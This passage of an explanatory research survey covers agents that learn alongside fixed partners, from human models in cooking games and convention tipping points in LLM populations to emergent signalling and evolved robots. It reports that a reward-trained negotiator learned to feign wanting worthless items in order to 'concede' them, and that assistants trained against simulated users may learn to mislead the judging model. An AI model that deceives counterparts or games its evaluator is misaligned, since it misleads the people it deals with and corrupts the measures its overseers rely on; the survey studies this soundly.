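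Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable games between people for each kitchen and split them into two sets. They trained a network on one set to predict what a person would do next, and used it as the learner's partner. They trained a second network in the same way on the other set and kept it for testing. When either network stayed in the same place for three steps, a hand-written rule made it choose a random action so that it wouldn't get stuck.

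The learner started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the frozen human model. Carroll and colleagues compared it with agents trained only by self-play and agents trained in a population, where altered copies of the best performers repeatedly replace the worst. Both kinds of agent did very well with partners like themselves, but with the human model reserved for testing, they struggled to match even a network that simply imitated people. The learner trained with the frozen human model did much better.

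The advantage was smaller with real people. Each of 60 people recruited online played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both other agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, it did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agents (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people earned more with it than with another person.

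Some of the learner's behaviour suggests that it had adopted human ways of working. In one kitchen, people use two pots, but the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one and waited by it while their human partner filled the other. The learner trained with the human model used both. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would go in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The learner trained with the human model often went along with the person's direction when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter route when going to collect soup.

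Another explanation is that the human model behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so its partner encountered more varied situations and became more robust. If so, it wouldn't matter whether the model resembled people. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely because training in a population should also make agents robust, yet the population-trained agents did no better than the self-play agents. They don't rule it out, however. Training with a partner that was equally random but not modelled on people would have tested this more directly.

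The learner also relied on its partner in ways that the shared reward could not penalise. In one starting position, it left most of the hard work to the human model. This isn't exploitation if only the soups count, but a person might mind doing most of the work.

The main objection to this approach is that a frozen model can't adapt as people do. In the cramped kitchen, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was in the way. People learned to expect this and stepped aside. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation helped the self-play agents most, which would explain why the gap between the agents was smaller with people than in simulation. A learner trained with the frozen model never sees its partner adapt, so it can't learn to make use of people's ability to do so. The model was also a poor imitation of people in two of the kitchens,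 where the learner did worse.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found further gaps in these human models by measuring what share of the onions and deliveries each player handled in three of the kitchens. People divided the work in ways that the models trained on their games never did. An agent could therefore do well with such a model and still fail with some people, so the test model used by Carroll and colleagues is a weaker check than their study with real players.

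### A few fixed agents among many learners

In a large population, learners mostly meet other learners, so a few fixed agents matter only if they can influence the rest. The number of fixed agents needed depends on whether the population already has a convention.

When a population has no convention yet, very few fixed agents may be enough to establish one. Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, studied populations in which each agent repeatedly plays a coordination game with randomly chosen others and learns from the results. According to Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka (2012), in *Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents*, Sen and Airiau found that in a population of 3,000, 4 agents (about 0.13%) that always chose the same one of two options could lead the population to adopt it. The two options were equally good, so the learners started with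 no reason to prefer either, and a small but constant influence could decide the outcome.

Fixed agents can also speed up agreement. In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007) placed 225 agents on a grid, where they learned to drive on the left or right by playing with their neighbours. Each driver got 4 points if both chose the same side and lost 1 if they chose different sides. One agent that always drove on the right did not change how quickly the population agreed, but two or three sped up agreement, and four sped it up further. The researchers also tried two fixed agents with opposite habits, expecting each one's neighbours to copy it. In the runs they show, all the learners ended up driving on the right instead.

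Franks and colleagues studied a harder problem with many more possible conventions. Each of 1,000 agents has a vocabulary that links ten words to ten concepts, which allows 10¹⁰ vocabularies. Agents communicate with their neighbours in a network, track how often they are understood, and sometimes replace part of their vocabulary with part of another agent's, a process that resembles artificial evolution. The influencer agents spread their vocabulary in the same way but never change it.

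In this setting, some conventions are better than others. A concept scores 1 if exactly one word refers to it, 1/2 if two words do, and 0 if none does, and a vocabulary's quality is the average over all ten concepts. For example, if two words share a concept and another concept has no word, the quality is (8·1 + 1/2 + 0)/10 = 0.85. Franks and colleagues consider 5% of the population about the largest share of influencers that anyone could realistically introduce. They found that relatively small proportions could lead the population to better vocabularies and increase the number of agents that shared one. Faulty or malicious agents can use the same mechanism to spread a bad vocabulary just as persistently.

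Changing an established convention is harder, because the learners have good reason to keep following it. In a simple invented model, everyone uses name A until a share c of the population commits to name B. All the other agents pick whichever name was more common among their last five partners. If a share x of all choices are B, the probability that at least three of five partners chose B is

M(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

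The population settles when x = c + (1 − c)M(x). With 10% committed agents, this happens at x ≈ 0.11, so hardly anyone else switches. With 20%, there is no solution below x = 1, so everyone eventually uses B. The tipping point is about 16.5%. Above it, each agent that switches makes others more likely to encounter a majority for B, so the change keeps spreading.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment with language models. Two agents at a time, drawn at random from a population of 24 copies of the same model, each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed what had happened in its last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models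 tested eventually agreed on one.

Populations could favor one letter even when their agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M available, agents running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose each about half the time in their first encounter, but they came to favor M after some mismatches. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Such asymmetries made populations more likely to settle on M.

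The researchers then started with populations that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to switch the population ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67%, a majority, with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Overturning the letter that the model favoured took more committed agents than overturning the other one. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, populations that had agreed on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10 to 40% and laboratory experiments with people that support a threshold of about 25%.

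The 2% result came from a population of 48 agents with a memory of three encounters, while the other models were tested with 24 agents and a memory of five. Two per cent of 48 is about one agent, so the result reflects the weakness of the existing convention as much as the power of a fixed minority. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the thresholds may be quite different for the much stronger models of 2026.

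Unlike the other agents, these language models kept the same weights throughout and adapted only through the record of recent encounters in their prompts. An agent with five encounters in its prompt loses all trace of an old convention after five more. If someone cleared the record, the agent would choose as it had in its first encounter, however long the population had agreed on a letter.

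## Do learners signal to fixed partners and read signals from them?

Learners can read signals from fixed partners and send signals to them, but these are separate abilities. In the lantern example, the receiver only needs to read signals and the sexton only needs to send them. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) compares learning on both sides at once to coevolution rather than simple optimisation. Fixing one side makes learning simple optimisation again, so the learner should acquire whichever of the two abilities increases its reward with that partner.

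### Messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls these two abilities positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than an empty message would. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also counts it as positive listening when a receiver processes a message and then disregards it. The narrower definition is easier to test because it requires a change in behaviour.

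Positive signalling can occur without positive listening. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of learners on one-round games in which each agent saw both players' payoffs, exchanged messages with the other and then chose an action. The payoffs changed at random every round. To find out whether the messages revealed the sender's next action, they calculated

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

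where p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occur together, and the sum runs over all such pairs. This quantity, called speaker consistency, is zero if the messages reveal nothing about the actions. The table gives its average for games with two, four and eight actions per player.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
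| Random messages replace the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages matched their next moves about as well when the other agent never received them as when it did. The correlation arose because each agent's network used the same internal features to choose the action and the message. Those features grouped situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. When separate networks chose the action and the message, the correlation almost disappeared.

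Lowe and colleagues also changed the messages, and nothing else, during test games. This had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The agents could predict each other's moves about as well from the payoffs alone, so the messages gave them little extra information. A learner whose fixed partner ignores all messages could likewise appear to signal to it.

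Correlations can also miss listening. Lowe and colleagues imagine a fixed sender that always truthfully announces its next action. In a simplified version of their example, the learner earns a point for matching the sender's action in half of the games and for choosing the opposite action in the other half. Whether it hears "A" or "B", a perfect listener plays A in half of its games and B in the rest. Its actions are therefore uncorrelated with the messages across all games, even though the message determines its action within each kind of game.

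A better test is to change the message while keeping the situation fixed, and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues call this measure the causal influence of communication. Removing the messages is less informative, because a neural network may perform badly on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

### Following a scripted expert

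A fixed partner can convey information without sending messages. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) placed learners in the same environment as a teacher carrying out a task, and found that reward alone could lead the learners to use what they saw the teacher do. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) describes that teacher as a scripted expert and reports that it helped only when it used information hidden from the learners.

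*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A learner cannot learn to follow an expert if it sees the complete state of its environment, keeps a separate value for each state and earns rewards that don't depend on the expert. The state already contains everything that affects its reward. The expert becomes worth watching when the learner can't see everything that affects its reward, or when its network doesn't represent every state separately.

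Even an informative expert may not help a learner that has yet to earn a reward. In an example from Ndousse and colleagues, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and only the goal earns a reward. Policy-gradient methods change a policy in the direction

Σ R_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where the sum runs over the steps of the game, R_t is the return after step t, and the gradient ∇ points towards policies that make action a_t more likely in situation s_t. If the learner watches an expert open the door but never reaches the goal itself, every R_t is zero, and so is the change.

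Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained their learners to predict what they would see next. Predicting this well requires a network to represent the other agents' movements, so it can learn from a demonstration before it receives any reward. Learners trained to predict benefited from the experts, while those without the prediction task mostly did not. Learners that had the prediction task and spent part of their training alone later did better on their own than agents that had only trained alone.

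Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted learners that could watch an expert once and then repeat its route without it. In their game, players visit spheres in a simulated 3D landscape in a repeating order that changes every episode. A player gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. The order works in both directions, so a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)! for n spheres, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. The expert is a hand-written bot that follows the correct order, and the learner earns points only for its own visits.

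During training, the expert disappears and reappears at random, so a learner that remembers the route can keep earning points while the expert is gone. If the expert were always present, the learner could do well by following it closely, and remembering the route would not increase its return.

To measure how much a learner gets from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues use

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

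Here E is the expert's score, and the other three terms are the learner's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for only the first half. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the learner scores 0 alone. A learner that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 when the expert stays throughout and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so its CT is ½·1 + ½·½ = 0.75. A learner that also remembers the route perfectly scores 20 both times, so its CT is 1. A learner that ignores the expert has a CT of about 0, however well it scores.

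The researchers then removed one ingredient of the training at a time, with ten training runs for each version:

| Missing ingredient | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | Scored nothing; learned to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | Scored nothing |
| Extra task of predicting the expert's position | Scored nothing; treated the expert as background noise |
| Disappearances of the expert | Learned to follow, but could not continue alone |

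The last version learned faster than the full one, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, an earlier account of the same project. A researcher who looked only at scores earned beside the expert would therefore have preferred the learner without memory.

In a small, empty landscape with four spheres, learners first explored without much success, then learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. CT approached 1 as they began to remember the route. It then fell back towards 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the order of the spheres by trial and error. They eventually outscored the expert, which was scripted to pass through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough.

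So the learners stopped relying on the expert once they no longer needed it. To prevent this, Bhoopchand and colleagues made the landscapes larger and harder as training progressed. Learners placed in the hardest landscapes from the start learned almost nothing.

The final tests used new landscapes and replaced the bot with playback partners, which were recordings of a person who had been told the correct order. In the earlier account, CT reached 0.85 with four spheres in an empty landscape, which is more than a learner could achieve by following alone. CT was lower with five spheres. All the recordings came from one member of the research team, so the result does not show that learners could follow people in general.

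Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed another test from research on animal imitation. Each order can be followed in two directions that earn the same reward, and the expert demonstrated one of them. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the learner made went in the direction the expert had shown.

The expert's route is useful to the learner as evidence about the correct order. Following it resembles adopting a convention, because the learner would have gone the other way if the expert had. But the two would lose nothing by going in opposite directions, so they have no coordination problem to solve.

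The learner also relied too much on that evidence. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the learner followed it and kept following it after the expert had left, losing points. It had trained only with near-perfect experts. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest adding unreliable experts and experts with different goals to training, so that agents learn when not to follow.

### Signals between learners that chase a scripted opponent

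Learners can also exchange signals with each other while the scripted agent plays against them. This was the arrangement in the chasing task of Grupen and colleagues, where three learners pursued a single evader. The evader followed a hand-written rule and never learned. At each step it moved in the direction θ that minimised

U(θ) = Σ (1/r_i) cos(θ − θ_i),

where r_i is the distance to pursuer i and θ_i is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The rule drives the evader towards the largest gap, with more weight on nearby pursuers. If the pursuers are equally far away to the east, north and west, for example, the east and west terms cancel and the evader runs south.

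The pursuers received 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 for every step without one. If they were faster than the evader, they could simply run straight at it, so Grupen and colleagues made them slower to force them to work together. Untrained pursuers almost never catch a faster evader, which leaves them with no success to learn from. The researchers dealt with this in two ways:

- The pursuers began with a speed 1.2 times the evader's, and the ratio fell in steps of 0.1 to 0.4.
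- At first, a simple rule that ran straight at the evader controlled the pursuers, and they learned from the captures it produced. They took over once they had this experience.

Neither measure was enough alone. After training with both, the pursuers could catch the evader while moving at half its speed. Grupen and colleagues compared them with three other teams, all of which failed once their speed dropped to 0.8 of the evader's. The first team's pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored each other. The second team followed a hand-written strategy that used the evader's own formula to surround it. The third team learned the same way as the successful one, but its members couldn't see each other.

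The third team provides the best evidence that the successful pursuers relied on signals. Its members could coordinate by always approaching from the same angles, but they could not adjust to each other during a chase. They differed from the successful pursuers only in what they could see, so the successful pursuers must have got useful information from seeing their teammates' positions.

Grupen and colleagues also measured the mutual information between a pursuer's action at one step and a teammate's action at the next. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the successful pursuers, compared with at most 0.15 for the other teams. It rose as the pursuers became slower and the task required closer teamwork.

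This measure relies on correlation, which is the weakness Lowe and colleagues identified. At low speeds it rose slightly even for the pursuers that ignored each other. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination" and attribute it to the evader. All three pursuers ran towards the same moving target, so they formed temporary triangles around it and their movements became correlated without any signal passing between them. Moving one pursuer in the simulation and checking how its teammates react would distinguish signalling from phantom coordination.

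The evader did not receive these signals as a partner would, although its rule did respond to the pursuers' positions. Because every team faced the same evader, the successful pursuers may have learned how to trap an evader that follows this particular rule, as well as how to work together. Testing them against an evader with a different rule would help show how much of their skill was general.

### Bargaining with a frozen partner

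Sending signals to a fixed partner is worthwhile only if the partner already responds to them. A script responds to whatever signals its author chose, but a network trained to imitate human conversation responds to much of ordinary language. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used such a network as a bargaining partner. Two players divide some books, hats and balls by chatting in English. The items are worth different amounts to each player, and neither can see the other's values. If they can't agree, neither gets anything.

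Lewis and colleagues first trained a network on a large set of negotiations between people to predict what a person would write. They then trained one copy further with reinforcement learning, using the value of its share as the reward, and kept the copy it bargained with frozen. They froze the partner because training both copies had made their language less like human language.

The learner obtained better deals from the frozen copy than the original network had. Lewis and colleagues improved the results further by having the model simulate several ways the conversation might continue before each reply, then choose the reply with the best expected outcome. Much of the improvement didn't carry over to negotiations with people, who reached agreement less often with the reward-trained models than with the one that only imitated human negotiators.

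Some of the learner's offers were deceptive, although nobody had programmed it to deceive. It would ask for an item that was worth nothing to it and later give that item up as if making a concession.

An invented example shows why it can pay. Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball, with these values:

| | Each book | Each hat | The ball | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
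| Frozen partner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

If the learner openly gives up the ball, the two might agree that the learner gets the books and one hat. The learner then earns 8 and the partner 5. If the learner instead pretends to want the ball, it can offer to give it up in return for the second hat. If the partner accepts, the learner earns 10 and the partner 3. The learner has then exploited the partner by gaining 2 points at its expense.

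The tactic works because the partner follows a convention. People usually ask for things they want, and the frozen network learned to respond accordingly. The learner uses this convention to its advantage rather than breaking with it. Lowe and colleagues found the reverse in their games, where agents ignored informative messages. Here, the deceived partner acts on a message that doesn't reflect what the sender wants.

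A partner that kept learning could stop this. If the learner asked for the ball whatever it was worth, the partner could learn nothing about its values from the request and would do better to ignore it. A frozen partner keeps making the same concession however often the learner repeats the trick.

### Why freezing the partner does not prevent language drift

Researchers call it language drift when a model that starts out using ordinary language moves away from it during reinforcement learning. This happens because the reward depends on what a message achieves, regardless of whether a person would write or understand it. If both agents are learning, the speaker can start using a word in a new way and the listener can adapt, so their language may change a lot without lowering their scores.

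A frozen listener prevents some of this. It will not learn a new meaning for "hat", so to get a hat, the speaker has to use words the listener already responds to correctly. But the speaker may still find odd phrases that work better on this listener than normal sentences do. Suppose the listener fetches the right object 90% of the time when the speaker writes "please bring the red ball", and 97% of the time when it writes "red red ball ball". If a correct response earns 1 point, reinforcement will favour the second phrase, although a person might find it confusing.

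This is overfitting because the speaker and listener share the reward. If their interests conflicted, a phrase that confused the listener into accepting a bad deal would be exploitation too. The attacker that beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo found board positions that had a similar effect on it.

One remedy is to penalise the speaker for departing from its original language. Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the speaker from before reinforcement. The training procedure can then maximise

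J(π) − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where J(π) is the expected reward, D measures how far the new policy's message probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(m)/π₀(m)] over the messages m that the new policy produces. If "red red ball ball" was originally 1,000 times less likely than the polite sentence, always using it instead costs an extra β·ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. It gains only 0.07 points, so any β above about 0.01 makes the polite sentence the better choice.

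Another remedy is to mix reinforcement learning with further training on human conversations, so that the agent remains likely to use ordinary wording. A third is to use reinforcement learning only to train the choice of general move, such as making or accepting an offer, and to generate the words with a model trained on human dialogue.

These remedies keep agents' language normal more reliably than they keep agents honest. "I'd really like the ball" is an ordinary sentence whether or not the speaker wants the ball, so a penalty on unusual wording does little to discourage lying. Restricting reinforcement to the choice of move doesn't rule out lying either, because asking for a worthless item and then conceding it are both normal moves.

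### Language models trained against frozen ones

More recent work applies the same arrangement to large language models. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, for example, a large language model plays Matching Pennies against a frozen model. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ.

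Suppose the frozen model chooses heads 60% of the time, and the learner wins a point for a match and loses one for a mismatch. The learner earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round by always choosing heads. This policy is as good as any against this opponent, but it makes the learner predictable, so an opponent that switched to always choosing tails would win every round.

In self-play, the opponent would learn to switch. The only policy an opponent can't exploit is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, which earns nothing on average. Self-play doesn't always learn this policy, though. When Lowe and colleagues trained two learners on games of pure conflict with fixed payoffs, the agents kept cycling between actions.

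*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models on games of this kind through self-play. The model plays many-turn games against continually improving versions of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. A frozen opponent stays the same, so once the learner has found a reliable way to beat it, further games give the learner little reason to learn anything else.

Self-play compares less favourably with training against a frozen partner when the aim is to communicate with people. Two copies that learn together can develop a private code, as in the Hanabi experiments, whereas a frozen language model keeps responding to ordinary language. Freezing the partner helps preserve a shared language, but it also gives the learner a fixed set of weaknesses to exploit, which self-play does not.

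Simulated users involve the same trade-off. These are language models that play a customer or a pupil, for instance, while another model learns to assist them. If the simulated user also judges whether the assistant has succeeded, the assistant may learn to say whatever persuades that particular model. Its score could then rise because it has become more helpful, adapted to the simulated user's habits, or learned to mislead that user. Cross-play with other simulated users can't show which of these happened if the same misleading claims work on all of them, so researchers also need to check whether the user's problem was solved.

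## What happens when evolved robots meet a partner that does not respond?

Robots that have evolved to coordinate with a responsive partner often fail when researchers replace that partner with a recording of it. How badly they fail depends on whether the task required the partner's responses. The evidence comes from evolutionary robotics, in which researchers use artificial evolution to design robot controllers, mostly in simulation. Many of these robots have no channel for messages, so any communication between them happens implicitly, through movement.

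### How robots evolve together

*Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction* (Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, 2007) explains the method with a robot that has to find a light. The researcher chooses the robot's body and the general form of its neural network, and evolution sets the connection strengths. The first robots have random connection strengths, and one that happens to drift towards the light scores slightly higher than one that stays still. After hundreds or thousands of generations of selection, the robots drive to the light. The score depends only on how close they get, so they may approach it forwards, backwards or in circles.

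Many of these robots use a continuous-time recurrent neural network. The activity yᵢ of neuron i changes according to

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + Iᵢ,

where zⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, between 0 and 1, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of its connection to neuron i. Iᵢ is the input from the sensors, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. If the input stays constant, the network may settle at an equilibrium, where its activity no longer changes. With a live partner the input rarely stays constant, because each robot's movements change what the other senses.

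Most reinforcement-learning experiments with fixed partners use them in training, then test the learner with other partners. Evolutionary roboticists usually do the reverse, evolving robots with clones or other members of the population and testing them with a fixed partner afterwards. This test can show whether the robots' coordination depends on the partner's responses, but not what the robots would have learned from a partner that never responded. An experiment by Hiroyuki Iizuka and Ezequiel Di Paolo is an exception, because their agents' scores during evolution depended partly on how they behaved with recorded partners.

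### A movement that settles who leads

Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, objected that earlier simulations had given agents a ready-made channel for signals. Signals and responses are each useless without the other, and a model that provides the channel in advance cannot explain how either got started. Quinn therefore gave his agents only wheels and short-range proximity sensors.

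The agents were simulated Kheperas, small cylindrical robots. Each pair had 10 seconds to move 25 cm from its starting point without colliding or moving out of sensor range, which was about 5 cm. This was ample time, since the robots could cover the distance in little more than 3 seconds at their top speed of 8 cm per second. The sensors register how near the other robot is but not which way it is facing. If both robots drive off, they lose each other, so one has to lead while the other follows.

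Quinn evolved populations of 180 robots for 2,000 generations. Each robot had 90 trials, each with a different partner from the population, and both partners received the same score. Of 30 runs, 27 produced robots that reliably solved the task. In the run that Quinn analysed most closely, a typical trial went as follows:

1. Both robots turn anticlockwise on the spot.
2. The first to face its partner drives up to it and rocks back and forth, staying between about 0.25 and 2 cm away.
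3. The other robot is still turning. Its partner is now so close that one of its sensors gives the maximum reading.
4. When the second robot has turned to face the first, it backs away, and the first robot follows.

The robot that lines up first therefore becomes the follower. Both robots have the same network, so their roles depend on where they start and how they interact. Quinn traced the behaviour to particular connections. If the sensor in front of the left wheel stays at its maximum for three consecutive steps, a neuron fires and makes the robot reverse. If another sensor detects the partner before this happens, the robot moves forward and produces the signal itself. From a minority of starting positions, the robots line up at nearly the same time and settle their roles in a more complicated way.

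The response evolved before the signal. For the first 50 generations or so, the robots mostly drove in a straight line. They then evolved to avoid collisions, which left some pairs stuck face to face, edging forwards and backwards. By generation 110, some robots had begun to back away after a long period of close contact. This worked only if the partner was of the older type that did not back away, because the partner then moved forward again and ended up following. Later robots evolved behaviour that made such encounters more likely. The movement that became the signal therefore began as a way to avoid collisions.

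### Coordination or communication?

In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman tested whether Quinn's result depended on the details of his robots. They kept the task but used different sensors and replaced the neural network with a short list of rules, each linking a pattern of sensor readings to a movement. In 30 runs, the most common and most successful strategy resembled Quinn's. The robots turned until one lined up, that robot moved back and forth, and the pair then left together, one of them in reverse.

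Arranz and colleagues doubted that this was communication. They applied Ruth Millikan's distinction between behaviour that relies on some regularity in the world and signals that exist because they convey information. Suppose a driver collecting a friend circles the block until the friend appears. The friend knows this habit and goes outside on seeing the car pass. The two have coordinated, but circling the block isn't a signal. If the driver instead sounds the horn three times and the friend comes out in response, the horn is a signal. Quinn's robots could be coordinating in the first way, each relying on the other to turn, line up and move as usual.

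If the back-and-forth movement were becoming a signal, evolution might exaggerate it to make it easier to recognise, as biologists think has happened with some animal displays. Arranz and colleagues tried to encourage this by adding noise to the sensors and giving some robots one or two bits of memory. Including the original experiment, they did 18 sets of 30 runs. Noise lowered the scores and memory raised them. Some robots with memory took two steps forward and two back instead of one each way, but there was no general trend, and these runs were not among the most successful. Arranz and colleagues concluded that the movement was at best a borderline case of signalling.

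Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Quinn's analysis of the network shows that one robot's approach causes the other to reverse, so the movement would pass Lowe and colleagues' test of positive listening for messages. Arranz and colleagues also require a history of selection for sending and receiving information. Quinn offers some evidence of such a history, since his robots evolved to make the response easier to trigger once it existed. But the robots had little to inform each other about, because they always started within sensor range, nothing else was in the arena, and the goal never changed.

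Shibuya, Iizuka and Yamamoto (2018), in *Evolution of communication through differentiation of communicative and goal-directed behaviors*, also questioned whether the robots settled their roles by interacting. For part of Quinn's experiment, the population contained two types of robot, one that backed away and one that didn't, so the roles might have come from differences between their controllers. This fairly describes the period from about generation 110 to 370, but Quinn reports that all the successful runs ended with a single type that could take either role.

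Shibuya and colleagues removed the possibility by giving three robots identical networks and placing them symmetrically. Their best team usually scored about 0.95 out of 1. The robots turned towards one another, rocked back and forth, and then left in formation, with one in front, one in the centre and one at the rear. To find out when the robots settled these roles, the researchers saved the state of a trial at each of its 300 steps and ran 100 new simulations from each saved state with different random noise. Before step 75, the noise could change which robot took which role, but from then on the roles always stayed the same. Slowing one robot from 8 to 6 cm per second made the journey slower but hardly changed how long the robots took to settle their roles.

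### Finding a partner on a line

In Quinn's task, the only object a robot could meet was its partner. Perceptual crossing adds decoys. The original experiment, by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart, used people. As Di Paolo and colleagues describe it, two blindfolded people each move a cursor along a line whose ends join up. They feel a touch on a finger whenever their cursor meets one of three things:

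- the other person's cursor
- an object that never moves
- a "shadow" that copies the other person's movements at a fixed distance

All three are the same size. The shadow copies a person's movements, but that person feels nothing when someone touches the shadow. Participants click when they think they have found the other person, and about 70% of their clicks are correct.

Yet participants can't tell the other person from the shadow by touch, and are equally likely to click after touching either. They succeed because they meet the other person more often. When two people touch each other's cursors, both turn back and so meet again. If someone touches a shadow instead, the other person feels nothing and moves on, taking the shadow along. Shadows caused about 15% of the touches and the fixed object about 33%, which leaves about 52% for the other person. If clicks are equally likely after touching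 the person or the shadow, correct clicks should outnumber clicks on the shadow by about 3.5 to 1.

Di Paolo and colleagues evolved pairs of simulated clones for the same task. The first agents stopped at whatever they touched. When the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it, the agents began to move back and forth across it, as people do. They quickly evolved to leave the shadow, but had more trouble with the fixed object, because two agents that turn back after each contact keep meeting in the middle, which feels much like crossing an object that stays put. The main difference is that contact with an agent moving the other way is shorter. The evolved agents relied on this difference, so they mistook a small enough fixed object for a partner.

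### When the partner is a recording

Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had two-month-old infants interact with their mothers by live video, then showed them a recording of their mother from earlier in the session. The recording showed the same movements, but the mother was no longer responding to what the infant did. The infants became distressed or withdrew. One explanation is that infants are born with a mental mechanism that detects whether someone is responding to them. Researchers in evolutionary robotics wanted to know whether much simpler agents would also behave differently with a recording.

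In Iizuka and Di Paolo's model, which Di Paolo and colleagues also describe, evolution selected for this difference directly. The agents moved along a line with a wall at each end, and came from two separate populations, so they were not clones. One agent only had to cross paths with its partner as often as possible. The other also had to avoid a recording of the partner. Its score for each partner was

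C_live × (20 − C_rec),

where C_live is the number of times it crossed the live partner and C_rec the number of times it crossed the recording, each capped at 20. An agent that crossed both 20 times would score zero, while one that crossed only the live partner 20 times would score 400.

The agents learned to tell a live partner from a recording by how the interaction unfolded, rather than by studying the partner's movements and then deciding. After both agents had moved to a wall, the one being tested drifted slightly back. A live partner, moving back and forth around it, met it and prompted it to return to the wall. A recording made the same kind of movements but at slightly the wrong time, so the agent kept drifting and the contact ended. The drift works like a probe of an unknown partner in the prisoner's dilemma, because what the agent does next depends on how the partner reacts.

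Evolution had rewarded these agents for leaving a recording, so it is unsurprising that they did. Froese and Di Paolo (2008) removed that reward in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction*, evolving their agents only to coordinate. Two clones had to make their last crossing as far as possible from where they started, in either direction. Each had three neurons and a single sensor that registered whether the two overlapped. Because the clones faced opposite ways, a rule such as "always go left" would have separated them. The sensor also gave the wrong reading 5% of the time.

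Froese and Di Paolo ran the evolution four times and tested the best pair. From one starting position, this pair averaged 268 points over 150 trials. They then took a recording of one agent's movements from the best trial, which had scored 321, and played it back to the agent's clone in another 150 trials. The average fell to 19. Recordings from the other trials gave similar results.

The network's settings explain the failure. The agent's speed depends on a left and a right motor neuron, with firing rates z_L and z_R between 0 and 1. From the settings that Froese and Di Paolo report, the speed to the right is

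v = 44.5(2z_R − 1) − 24.9(2z_L − 1).

This gives the following speeds, in units of distance per unit of time:

| Situation | z_L | z_R | Speed to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady travel with a live partner (approximate) | 0 | 1 | 69.4 |
| Equilibrium with constant contact | 0.95 | 1 | 22.1 |
| Equilibrium without contact | 0.30 | 0 | −34.5 |

Each time the agent touches a live partner, the partner moves away slightly and the contact ends. Because contact is intermittent, the network never reaches either equilibrium. A recording doesn't move away in response to touch, so the contacts last longer, the left motor neuron becomes more active, and the agent slows down. The recording then moves ahead, the contact ends, and the network settles into the equilibrium where the agent travels the opposite way. The agent cannot find its partner again.

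### Strangers and a moving decoy

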